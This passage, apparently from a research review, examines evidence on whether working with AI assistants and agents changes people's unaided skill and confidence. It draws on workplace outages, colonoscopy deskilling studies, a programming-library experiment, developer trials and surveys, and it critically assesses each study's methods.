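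Success on assisted work doesn't predict confidence perfectly either. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot got many more practice problems right than the control group, but felt no more capable afterwards. They may have known that they had copied the answers and so discounted their success, as Bandura would expect, though not enough to notice that they had learned less. Students with the tutor version had worked through the problems themselves, one hint at a time, so they had more reason to credit themselves. That may be why they overestimated how well they did on the exam. If so, hints protect skill better than answers do, but can lead students to overestimate that skill more.

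Sitting an exam without AI did not correct these beliefs, because students rated themselves before they knew their marks. A school that wants students to know what they can do alone has to give them unaided work and then show them the results. If it also asked them to predict their marks beforehand, it would see who is relying on the wrong evidence while there is still time to practise.

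## Trials and performance records from workplaces

Employers rarely test what staff can do without AI, as schools do with exams, so researchers have looked for times when AI was missing from ordinary work, for example because the software had crashed or a clinic had switched it off for the day. In one company, support staff who had worked with AI stayed faster without it, but doctors at four Polish clinics found fewer growths without AI than they had before they started using it.

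### Customer support during a crash

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answer customers' questions about business software by text chat. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies based on each chat, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced.

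New workers solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. Those without AI took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had AI from the start took two. This doesn't show that they learned faster, because they may only have been sending what the AI suggested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for that reason.

Crashes helped the researchers tell whether workers had learned from the AI or only copied it. The system sometimes went down for a few minutes to a few hours, leaving workers to answer customers without suggestions. One morning in September 2020, an engineer brought it down while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. A crash like this works as a natural test because its cause has nothing to do with how good the workers are. It can also affect one person and spare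 another on the same shift, depending on when they logged in. Workers who had only copied the AI should have slowed to their pace before the company introduced it, while those who had learned from it should have stayed faster.

When outages cut off the AI, workers who had used it for three months were still much quicker than before they had it, but those who had used it for one month were not. Across all the outages, chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before the AI arrived, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working.

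These figures need some caution, because it would be odd if people worked faster without an assistant than with one. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and customers may have had simpler questions at those times. The researchers could also measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether it solved the problem. A short chat may mean a good answer or a customer who gave up. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that a similar assistant helped staff respond faster but did not reduce how often customers had to try again.

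An outage of a few hours also can't show how people would manage without the AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask workers how confident they felt when the suggestions disappeared.

The gains during outages came from workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month with it. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they had the AI, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. For example, a worker might follow a suggestion to sum up the problem halfway through a chat, find that customers like it, and keep doing it. But newer workers followed more of the suggestions and also had more to learn, so their inexperience may explain part of the difference.

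In the school trials and the fraction experiments, people who took answers from AI tended to learn less. These support workers also took answers from AI, but they still did most of the work themselves. On average they followed only 38% of its suggestions, and in about a third of their chats it offered none. So they were practising without it every day, long before it crashed.

Evidence from programmers seems to point the other way. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment in which less experienced developers produced more and better work when they did not have ChatGPT. According to the review, this suggests that ChatGPT had been lowering their performance. It doesn't show whether they had learned anything, because measuring learning requires comparing people's unaided work from before and after they used AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues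 did.

The support workers also seem to have received some credit that belonged to the AI. Customers became less likely to ask for a manager, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpreted as a sign that they doubted the worker's competence less. In the pay experiments, people thought less of workers they knew had used AI, but these customers saw only better replies from a person and probably didn't know AI had helped write them.

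### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

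*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

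The doctors were not randomly assigned to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Doctors find adenomas more often in older people and in men, so these two changes should have roughly cancelled out. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimated fall in detection hardly changed.

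The researchers could not adjust properly for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. This gap is serious because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas to find. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

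Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised a different objection in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). He suggested that the sharp rise in workload, not the AI, may explain the fall. Tired or hurried doctors would miss more. However, the extra examinations partly replaced screening, so the doctors' workload may have risen by less than the near doubling in the figures.

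In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Detection therefore fell both with and without AI. This could happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas, if the doctors were overworked, or if the doctors had become less attentive and the AI made up for only part of that. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

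If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In three months, doctors with decades of experience could more easily get used to a system that points out adenomas than forget what an adenoma looks like.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

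| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Afterwards their rate seems to have stayed above its starting level, but their last group of patients was older, and that gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences. The experienced doctors' rate never changed reliably. So neither group seems to have learned anything lasting from the AI or lost anything by using it.

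Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors they studied had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any harm may therefore be temporary. An analyst who has AI on Monday but not on Tuesday may spend Tuesday half expecting it to catch mistakes, while someone who knows it is gone will start checking again.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of experience during the trial, which may have hidden some damage. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. Even so, the trial weakens the case that AI erodes doctors' skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such erosion in only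 one study, the Polish one.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Both the support staff and the doctors already knew their jobs when AI arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who had to learn something new. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A random half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

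The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not reliably faster either, but everyone in it finished both tasks. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers learned less about an unfamiliar tool when they used AI.

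Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it made more mistakes. The typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people could fix those only by learning how it works. In Bandura's terms, people without AI had setbacks to overcome that the AI group mostly didn't face.

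The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
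| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored about 33% on average. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. Those who had AI write everything saved a few minutes but learned little. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

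These groups are tiny, and the 86% in the last row comes from two people. Participants also chose their own approach. The four who kept asking AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because they left the thinking to the AI, or they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

The programmers who worked without AI also said they had learned more, and they were right. Some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The Turkish students who used an ordinary chatbot showed no such awareness, but the programmers filled in the survey after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know.

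The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned the same $150 however much they learned. Someone who needed Trio for their job would have more reason to understand it and more chances to catch up later.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

Before their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. They solved the problem only by switching to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens.

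*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on their own software projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

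METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By then many used agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) announced in February that it would redesign the trial because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one developer did none of the tasks assigned without it.

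The results were hard to interpret. Developers from the original trial now seemed to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both figures could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the tasks missing from the trial were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

METR didn't ask these developers whether they had lost confidence in themselves, but their comments suggest other reasons for their choices. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. That developer didn't doubt that they could do the work, and even knew how long it would take. The typical developer in the trial had ten years' experience.

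Pay may matter too, because METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. Suppose a developer values their time at $100 an hour. At the new rate, they lose $50 for every hour they spend on the trial, so a job costs them $100 if it takes two hours with AI and $1,000 if it takes 20 hours without. At the old rate, they would gain $50 an hour, so the 20-hour job would leave them $1,000 ahead. The developer could therefore refuse the job at the new rate and accept it at the old one with no change in their confidence in their ability.

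Some of the reluctance was about how the work feels, since people can prefer using AI even when they can still work well without it. Another developer said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The office workers who became bored when they went back to working alone may have felt the same.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured both motives in a controlled experiment. People gave the AI more tasks when they had less confidence in their own judgement, but their belief in the AI's accuracy had a larger effect. A developer who thinks highly of an agent may refuse to work without it and still be as confident in their own ability as before. To tell the motives apart, METR could ask developers to rate their chances of finishing each job without AI, then offer higher pay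 for doing a random selection of the jobs that way. Developers who expect to succeed and accept the higher pay were refusing in order to save time.

### Handing whole jobs to agents

Field studies of agents have mostly measured how much people produce. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who took up these agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study.

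The figure doesn't measure what an engineer contributed to each change or could have done alone. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code. That might have been another natural test, but the company told them to switch to the other agent, so they didn't have to go back to working alone.

Engineers were also more likely to try Copilot CLI when people around them used it. The odds were 82% higher if their own manager used it. They may have learned to use it by watching others, or felt that a manager who uses an agent is unlikely to think less of them for using one.

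With an agent, people can deliver work in areas they have never learned. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) tracked 5,346 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month before adopting Claude Code, and 2.5 more in the month they adopted it. Quispe and Xu call this "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python programmer can deliver a program in Rust by telling an agent what to build and checking the result, but may still be unable to write Rust.

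There is weak evidence that some of them did learn. When Quispe and Xu left out every change that named Claude as co-author, about two-thirds of the increase remained. They treat the remaining changes as the developers' unassisted work. But developers can remove Claude's name or get help from another chatbot, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that public records miss AI use of this kind. Developers also chose when to adopt Claude Code, and some may have installed it because they had already decided to start a Rust project.

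There is little direct evidence about skill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions a study in which students with coding agents completed more at first but understood the code less well. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, since people don't have to work out what to ask at each step.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were comfortable delegating to AI during an observed work session felt more successful and were much more confident in the result than others, although their work was no more complete or valid. One designer who distrusted AI, and didn't know the subject well enough to do without it, finished 63% of the task but gave their own success and confidence the lowest possible rating. These ratings are about the finished work and don't measure people's confidence in working alone.

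### Why some workers gained and others did not

The table compares the cases in which researchers measured what people could do without AI.

| Study | What the AI supplied | Workers' earlier skill | How they could learn from mistakes | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | From new to expert | Customers' reactions | Faster |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Alerts | Expert | Little, because missed growths stay hidden | Fewer adenomas found |
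| Pedersen and colleagues | Alerts | From trainee to expert | The same | No reliable change |
| Shen and Tamkin | Explanations or finished code | Good at Python, new to Trio | Error messages, but AI users saw fewer | Lower quiz scores |

Feedback may explain much of the difference. A support worker who sends a suggested reply finds out within a minute whether it worked, and can use the same approach the next day. A programmer who pastes in correct code gets no error message, so never discovers what they had misunderstood. In colonoscopy, an alert can show a doctor something they had overlooked, but once the AI is off, nothing tells them about a missed adenoma, so a doctor whose attention has slipped may not notice for months.

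How much people can gain from AI depends on what they already know. The support software passed on habits of the best workers, so beginners had more to learn from it than experts did. In the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the quality of the most skilled workers' chats fell slightly with AI. At Alibaba, customers' ratings rose most for the weakest staff and fell for the strongest. Experts may do worse when they accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply themselves. The Trio experiment illustrates that experts in one task can be beginners in another.

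The same AI system might suggest a clearer explanation for the rise in claims, flag a total that looks wrong, or write an analyst's whole report. The suggested explanation is most likely to teach the analyst something if they use it in a meeting and see whether the manager is convinced. The analyst learns least from a finished report, unless they ask how the AI reached its conclusions. This is a reasonable guess from four studies that differed in many ways, including what they measured, so faster chats and a lower quiz score can't be compared directly.

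None of these workplace studies measured self-efficacy for unassisted work, so it is unclear whether the support workers knew how much they had learned. Fewer new workers left the company once they had AI, perhaps because they felt more capable, but customers had also become more polite. Workers who credited the software for their faster chats may have dreaded the next outage even though they would have handled it well. The Polish doctors could have overestimated their unassisted skill, because they would not have noticed in their daily work that they were finding less.

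## Surveys and interviews

Unlike the workplace trials, surveys ask employees about their confidence, sometimes over many months. Their results seem to conflict, because employees who collaborate more with AI tend to report more self-confidence, while those who depend on it report less.

### Collaboration and dependence

*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (Sun, Hu and Su, 2026) surveyed 516 Chinese knowledge workers three times, two weeks apart, in early 2025. The first questionnaire asked how much they collaborated with AI, the second about creative self-efficacy, and the third about engagement, or how energetic, dedicated and absorbed they felt at work. Employees who collaborated more with AI had higher creative self-efficacy (a coefficient of 0.32) and were more engaged (0.37). The first coefficient means that someone one standard deviation above average in collaboration was about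 a third of a standard deviation above average in creative self-efficacy. Differences in collaboration accounted for just under 10% of the variation in creative self-efficacy.

In one analysis, Sun and colleagues report a negative link between creative self-efficacy and engagement (−0.46), which they count as support for their theory. Elsewhere in the paper the two have a positive correlation of 0.53, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

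In *Unpacking the dual psychological paths of employee-AI collaboration on creativity*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 733 employees of six Chinese technology firms once each. They found a similar link between collaboration with AI and self-efficacy (0.39). Employees who collaborated more also felt more pressure to perform (0.33).

The longest survey has the least encouraging result for employees. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* (Wen, Lei and Liu, 2025) measured 1,108 Chinese employees' dependence on AI in June 2024, their self-efficacy at work that December and their engagement the following June. More dependent employees had lower self-efficacy six months later (coefficient −0.38). Those one standard deviation above average in dependence scored about 1.4 points lower on a scale from 6 to 30. More dependent employees were also less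 engaged after a year, and their lower self-efficacy statistically accounted for about 40% of that difference.

*The Hidden Cost of AI-Supported Learning Collaboration* (Feng and Sudiarta, 2026) surveyed 212 students at two Chinese universities at one point in time. Students who involved AI more in their learning had more trouble studying independently (0.53) and felt more anxious about reading (0.29) and writing (0.34) without AI.

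The table shows typical questions from each survey. Feng and Sudiarta measured low self-efficacy, so the table reverses the sign of their result.

| Survey | Typical statement about AI | Typical statement about confidence | Link between AI and self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | "AI participates in my forecasting process" | "I think I am good at proposing novel ideas" | +0.32 |
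| Guo and colleagues | "AI participates in my decision-making process" | "With my intelligence, I can definitely deal with unexpected situations" | +0.39 |
| Wen and colleagues | "I rely too much on AI" | "I am always able to solve difficult problems" with effort | −0.38 |
| Feng and Sudiarta | "AI participates in my knowledge-sharing process" | "I struggle to independently focus on the main points" | −0.53 |

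### Different questions about AI and confidence

Wen and colleagues asked employees how much they used AI as well as how much they depended on it. The analysis that linked dependence to lower self-efficacy also linked heavier use to very slightly higher self-efficacy (0.06). So among equally dependent employees, those who used AI more were, if anything, a little more confident.

About 62% of these employees used AI for less than half an hour a day, so few of them can have handed over most of their jobs. Wen and colleagues' questions, adapted from a smartphone-addiction scale, cover things like feeling upset without AI and failing to cut down. An analyst who uses AI for four hours a day but could manage without it would therefore score lower than one who uses it for twenty minutes and panics when it is down. The second analyst may be an anxious person who doubted their own ability long before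 AI arrived.

Dependence on AI can go with better outcomes. In *Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?*, a study of sports undergraduates, students who scored higher for dependence were more creative and more often became fully absorbed in their training.

The statements about confidence differ too. Sun and Guo's surveys don't mention working without AI. An employee who says they are good at proposing novel ideas may be counting on a chatbot's help, so the answer may partly reflect AI self-efficacy. Feng and Sudiarta asked students whether they struggled to do things "independently". The same person could therefore look confident in Sun and Guo's surveys but not in Feng and Sudiarta's.

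*How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn* (Petrova, 2026) describes another student survey, in which Zhao and Gu questioned 487 undergraduates in Henan Province, China, about "thoughtless" AI use, meaning adopting AI text without checking or understanding it. Students who scored higher for thoughtless use had less academic self-efficacy, less motivation and less ability to direct their own learning. However, the questions about AI use overlap with the questions about confidence.

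However, the measure of thoughtless use included the statement that "generative AI is more capable than I am" in learning and solving problems. Students who agree with it are already expressing low confidence, so some link with low self-efficacy was almost guaranteed. Another statement was about putting tasks into AI to get answers or ideas, which a thoughtful student might also do. According to Petrova's headline, AI harms students' ability to learn, but Petrova points out in the article that students with low self-efficacy may simply be more likely to use AI thoughtlessly.

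### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Two surveys could therefore get opposite results if agreement means high confidence in one and low confidence in the other.

In Guo and colleagues' survey, agreeing with the statements indicated more collaboration, self-efficacy, initiative, pressure and creativity. All five measures correlated positively with one another, from 0.47 to 0.61. Employees who felt more pressure to perform also tended to rate themselves as more capable. This may be true of ambitious people in technology firms, but a general habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce the same pattern.

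Feng and Sudiarta used very similar statements about AI, but agreeing with their statements about confidence indicated low confidence. They also found a positive correlation between agreement with the two sets, and concluded that AI collaboration undermines self-efficacy.

Suppose AI use is unrelated to confidence, but a habit of agreeing with statements accounts for 30% of the variation in answers to the questions about each. The two sets of answers will then have a correlation of 0.30. Whether AI use appears to go with high or low confidence will depend on whether the researchers wrote "I am good at this" or "I struggle with this." The habit would have to be much stronger to explain all of Feng and Sudiarta's 0.53, so it probably explains only part of it.

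Both teams checked for this kind of problem by calculating how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor could explain. Guo and colleagues got 39.2%, below their limit of 40%, and Feng and Sudiarta got 40.0%, below their limit of 50%. Guo and colleagues also ran a second check and concluded that serious bias was unlikely. But neither test can show whether people would have given the same answers to statements worded the other way round.

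Sun and colleagues waited two weeks between questionnaires, but this doesn't remove the problem, because people who tend to agree will probably still do so two weeks later. The negative link Wen and colleagues found between dependence and confidence is harder to explain this way. People who agreed with everything would have looked both dependent and confident, which would have hidden the link.

### Low confidence may come first

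Another weakness of Wen and colleagues' survey is that they measured self-efficacy only once. An employee who relied on AI because they already had little confidence in June 2024, and who had just as little in December, would look the same in the results as one whose confidence had fallen. Wen and colleagues accounted for employees' engagement in June but not their confidence. They describe their evidence as correlational, although the paper also refers to the "negative impact" of dependence.

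*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* comes closer to tracking change, because it is a diary study that followed Chinese design students over 14 days of teaching and compared each student's days with that student's own average. Students were very slightly more confident about learning design after a day of using AI more than usual (0.043), and they used AI very slightly more after a day of feeling more confident than usual (0.059). Confidence and use therefore seem to affect each other, or at least to follow each other.

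Students who had more everyday hassles at the start used more AI on average and had less confidence. A survey comparing a stressed student with a relaxed one could therefore find that AI users were less confident, even if both students felt slightly better the day after using it. Similarly, an analyst with too many reports to write may both turn to AI and start to doubt themselves because of the workload.

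Employees who were already inclined to take charge may benefit most. Guo and colleagues asked how often people did more than their job required. Among employees who scored high on this kind of initiative, the link between collaboration and self-efficacy was about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 among those who scored low. The link between collaboration and pressure was about 0.1 among high scorers and almost 0.6 among low scorers. Employees who experiment with AI may feel in control of it, while others may feel that it has only raised their boss's expectations.

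### Changing or rejecting suggestions

Baldeo surveyed 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada for *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (2026). People who changed or rejected the AI's suggestions had more confidence and felt more ownership of the work. Those who relied on AI more had less confidence.

The sample is large but not representative. According to AfroTech, Baldeo recruited people through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, and sought people who already used AI in their everyday work. That leaves out anyone who tried AI, felt worse and stopped. A press release from ID Quotient Advisory Group, the firm in Baldeo's contact address, promotes the study's advice to use AI as a thought partner and not as a substitute for judgement. The firm has an interest in publicizing that advice, so it would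 help if independent researchers repeated the survey.

Changing a suggestion may make people more confident, because it reminds them that they have knowledge the AI lacks. But people also need some knowledge to see that a suggestion is wrong. An analyst who remembers last year's hailstorm can reject the AI's theory that fraud caused the rise in claims, while a new colleague may have no reason to doubt it. Because of this difference in knowledge, the analyst would report more changes and more confidence than the colleague, even if making changes had no effect on confidence.

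*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, supports the idea that confidence affects how people treat AI output. Workers described real tasks they had done with AI, and the survey distinguished their confidence in themselves from their confidence in AI. They reported thinking critically about 555 of the 936 tasks (59%).

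Participants reported thinking critically more often when they trusted themselves, including their ability to judge the AI's output, and less often when they trusted the AI. They mostly described critical thinking as making sure the result was good enough. For example, a teacher who asked for a picture about hand washing noticed that the result had no soap dispensers and changed the request. A social-care worker asked whether the AI's suggestions would work in organisations with little money or equipment.

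Workers also said they sometimes didn't check the AI's answers because they saw no need to, were short of time, or didn't know enough about the subject to improve on them. The last reason fits the idea that people need confidence, or the knowledge behind it, before they can use AI critically.

However, Lee and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own thinking. People who consider themselves capable may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Those who felt more capable said that critical thinking took more effort with AI, especially when they had to evaluate and apply its answers, which suggests that they did more than describe themselves that way. But only a test with deliberate mistakes in the AI's output could show whether they caught more mistakes.

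### Checking the surveys against experiments

Experiments support part of Baldeo's result. Professionals told to copy AI text ended up with less confidence and a weaker sense of ownership than those who wrote alone. Because researchers assigned each person's task, earlier differences in confidence can't easily explain the gap. It is therefore reasonable to believe that passively accepting AI text can reduce confidence, at least for a short time.

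The studies give less support to the idea that collaborating with AI makes people more confident about working alone. Collaboration made no meaningful difference to the professionals' confidence in working alone. Some students became more confident after using a chatbot or an AI tutor, but often without a matching gain in skill.

Experiments also suggest that low confidence can lead people to hand over work, as in Miller and her associates' studies of threats. The helper in those studies was a person, not an AI, but the result makes it risky to assume that AI is the cause when dependence on it is linked to low self-efficacy. Low self-efficacy could be both a cause and an effect of dependence, as in the vicious circle that Bandura described.

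No experiment has shown that depending on AI for months lowers self-efficacy at work, or that using AI makes people anxious about reading and writing without it. So far, both concerns rest only on associations. Office workers became more bored when they went back to working without AI, but boredom is different from anxiety. To test for a lasting effect, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of employees to do one task a week without AI, and measure all employees' confidence in unaided work at the start, after six months and after a year.

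### Interviews with Anthropic's engineers

A person can become more sure of some abilities and less sure of others. A single self-efficacy score can hide this, but people can describe it in interviews. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers about its own AI system, Claude, and on interviews with 53 of them.

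Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff knew that their answers weren't anonymous. They had more reason to exaggerate the benefits than the drawbacks, so their complaints are probably more trustworthy than their praise. Anthropic also interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who may have had unusually strong opinions.

Many respondents said they now took on a wider range of work. They estimated that without Claude they would not have done 27% of the work they did with it. One engineer, who had been "scared to touch" things outside their expertise, now felt able to work on databases and website interfaces. That confidence applies to working with Claude, and the engineer might be just as scared to do the same work without it.

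Another engineer, who normally worked on back-end software, used Claude to build a complex user interface. The surprised designers asked whether the engineer had made it, and the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." The engineer also said that they could not have built it themselves. Most of the people who published AI-written postcards signed their own names, but this engineer turned down the credit colleagues offered. Doing so may be easier at a company where using Claude well carries no stigma.

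Engineers also worried about losing skills. One used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and no longer knew the answers from memory. Others missed what they used to learn by accident while debugging, because Claude took them straight to the problem. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to check Claude's code than about losing the ability to write code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it.

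One person was sure that their skills were fading but didn't mind, and thought the skills would come back if needed. Another sometimes solved a problem alone to stay sharp, even when Claude could have done it. This resembles the independent practice that Bandura's therapists gave their clients, except that the engineer did it on their own initiative.

Whether engineers were still proud of their work depended on what they had enjoyed about it. One, who had programmed for 25 years, said that "feeling competent in that skill set" was central to their satisfaction at work. Another had discovered that they enjoyed what they got out of writing code more than writing it. Respondents to Wei and colleagues' survey felt ownership when they had led the process, but engineers who had enjoyed doing the work by hand did not find leading Claude an adequate substitute.

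The interviews date from when engineers still did much of the work themselves. In August 2025, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and one engineer had not written any for five months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The figure also doesn't measure what engineers could do alone.

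In June 2026 Anthropic published a much larger survey, this time of its customers, that linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over whole tasks more often were just as likely as others to say they learned more, and more likely to say their skills had gained value.

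Anthropic points out that people can lose skills even while they report learning more. Someone who hands whole tasks to AI, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had it write all their code, may learn a lot about directing AI but very little about doing the tasks. The survey also left out people who rarely used Claude, and those who felt they were learning nothing may have been less likely to keep using it.
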